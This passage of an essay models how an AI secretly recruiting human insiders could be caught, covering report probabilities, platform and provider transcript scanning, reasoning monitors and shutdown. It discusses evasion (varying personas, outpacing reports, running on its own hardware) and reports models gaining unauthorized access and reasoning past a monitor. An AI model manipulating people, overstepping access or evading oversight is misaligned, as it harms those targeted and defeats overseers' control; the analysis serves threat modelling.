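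The story is a thought experiment, and it depends on everyone around the politician relying on the same AI or on AIs that cooperate. The essay argues that governments are adopting AI quickly, and cites a January 2026 announcement that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But that would put two competing systems in one department. If the two contradicted each other about the adviser, the politician would at least have a reason to check. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't save her, because rival AIs might collude, might never see each other's claims, or might leave her unsure which to believe.

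The adviser could also walk into her office and defend himself. According to the essay, she would probably treat his defense as one argument against many. That seems too pessimistic when she can verify the claim. If the AI says he was absent on Tuesday and he spent Tuesday with her sister's campaign, she can check with a phone call. The essay's prediction is more plausible when the claim is vague, such as that his judgment has declined. Its proposed defenses include putting competing AIs in a position to catch each other's lies, and offering an AI some reward for reporting its own.

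### The chance of at least one report

If each of N approaches has a chance q of leading to a report, and the approaches are independent, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The term (1 − q)^N is the chance that everyone stays quiet. For some invented values of q, the formula gives:

| Chance of a report per approach | 10 approaches | 200 approaches | 10,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
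| 5% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |

The chance that a recipient reports a message might be about 5 percent for people with security training and 0.01 percent for members of the public, who would mostly just delete an odd message. Even at the lower rate, a million messages to the public would produce about 100 reports. If the AI wrote to all 400 of the Australians who advertise their AUKUS work, the 5 percent rate would produce about 20.

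The AI may not mind a report if it has already found its helper. Suppose each approach ends in a yes with probability p, in a report with probability q, and otherwise in nothing. If the AI makes one approach after another until something happens, then

chance that a yes comes before a report = p / (p + q)

The number of approaches doesn't appear in this formula, so being able to make more of them doesn't improve the odds. If one person in 1,000 would say yes, the chance is 91 percent among members of the public who report 0.01 percent of approaches, but only 2 percent among trained insiders who report 5 percent.

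Parallelism can still help through speed. If the AI approaches everyone at once, one person may agree to help and another may report it on the first morning. The outcome then depends on whether the helper finishes before anyone acts on the report. The AI could succeed this way if it only needs a stranger to put up a poster, but probably not if it has to spend 18 months gaining Colin's trust.

Long relationships also add to N, because every month is another chance for someone to have second thoughts. If an insider has a 2 percent chance per month of reporting the contact, the chance of a report over 18 months is about 30 percent. With ten insiders at the same time, the chance of at least one report is 97 percent. The AI would be more likely to find an insider who helps, but it would almost certainly have to deal with a report first.

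### Where the formula goes wrong

People who work together don't report independently. If Colin mentions at lunch that a friendly recruiter keeps asking about his servers, and a colleague has heard from one too, both become much more likely to report it. Approaching several people in one office can therefore be riskier than the formula implies. It can also be less risky if reporting rates differ between offices. Suppose people in half the offices report 10 percent of approaches and people in the other half report none. An AI that makes ten approaches in one randomly chosen office has a 67 percent chance of not being reported, compared with 60 percent if everyone reported 5 percent of approaches.

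A report also exposes an operation only if somebody follows it up. Colin's manager may just tell him to block the account. A platform may remove one profile without checking who else it messaged. If only one report in 100 leads to an investigation, the 100 reports from a million messages give a 63 percent chance of at least one investigation instead of near certainty. Reports about a dozen personas, sent to a dozen employers, may stay in separate files for years.

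But when someone investigates, one report can expose many conversations. If the AI has used similar wording with everyone, an investigator can search for it. Publicity has a similar effect. After MI5's November 2025 alert named two LinkedIn profiles, a councillor reported having been approached, according to ICAEW's *November cyber roundup* (2025). People who had ignored a message or answered it politely could now search their inboxes for those names.

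An AI could limit the damage by varying its style and accounts, but it can't be sure it has removed every similarity, since it doesn't know which ones an investigator will notice.

### What platforms and AI providers can detect

An AI can be exposed even if none of its targets reports it. In the AISI incident, general security monitoring alerted the institute's security team to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then found the malicious code, and they stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had started on July 25, three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

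AISI could stop the runs because it controlled the machines. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. A platform can take these steps even when the AI is running elsewhere, because the platform controls the accounts. But a profile that sends ten polite messages a week looks like any other recruiter's, and the platform can't follow a conversation that moves to another service.

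A company that runs the model sees every word, but it has to know what to look for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, and that the company discovered a fourth case, from January, only after staff found that set in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases but no others as serious.

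So a provider can search a huge number of records, even if it took seven months to find one of the cases. These records were mostly from the company's own tests and training runs, and web addresses are easy to search for. A chat in which an AI asks Colin how his week went contains nothing as distinctive as a web address. But if Colin reported it, the provider would have exact sentences to search for and could find the other conversations much faster. Holding many conversations through one provider takes little effort, but it also makes them easy to find together.

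Reading the model's reasoning might reveal a plan that its messages hide. But a model can deceive itself, or at least write as if it had. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers say Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

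An AI running on its own hardware would have no provider to read its conversations. It would still leave traces on the platforms where it talks to people, and someone might notice the hardware.

### If people find out

The blogger who ran the 2023 polls on a ten-step takeover plan argues that an AI would not have to keep its plan secret. In the blogger's view, people who learned that a hostile AI was gathering money and power would disagree about what to do. Companies that profited from the AI would defend it, and the AI would join the debate. Even if most governments agreed to shut it down, by then it would be running on more machines than they could find.

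Parts of this are plausible. Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o without any sign that the model had asked them to. Foreign intelligence services have kept approaching people on LinkedIn despite years of public warnings, because when they are exposed they lose only a fake profile, and their officers are safe at home.

But the blogger's AI already has money, helpers and power by the time people try to stop it, and it has prevented any rival AI from existing. An AI that is still trying to win over Colin has much less. His employer can cancel his access card without a worldwide agreement, and without knowing whether the person who wrote to him was an AI, a foreign spy or a thief. If nobody could find or switch off the machines the AI ran on, it would survive this and could try someone else under a new name. But if it ran only on the server Colin was about to shut down, it would not get another chance.
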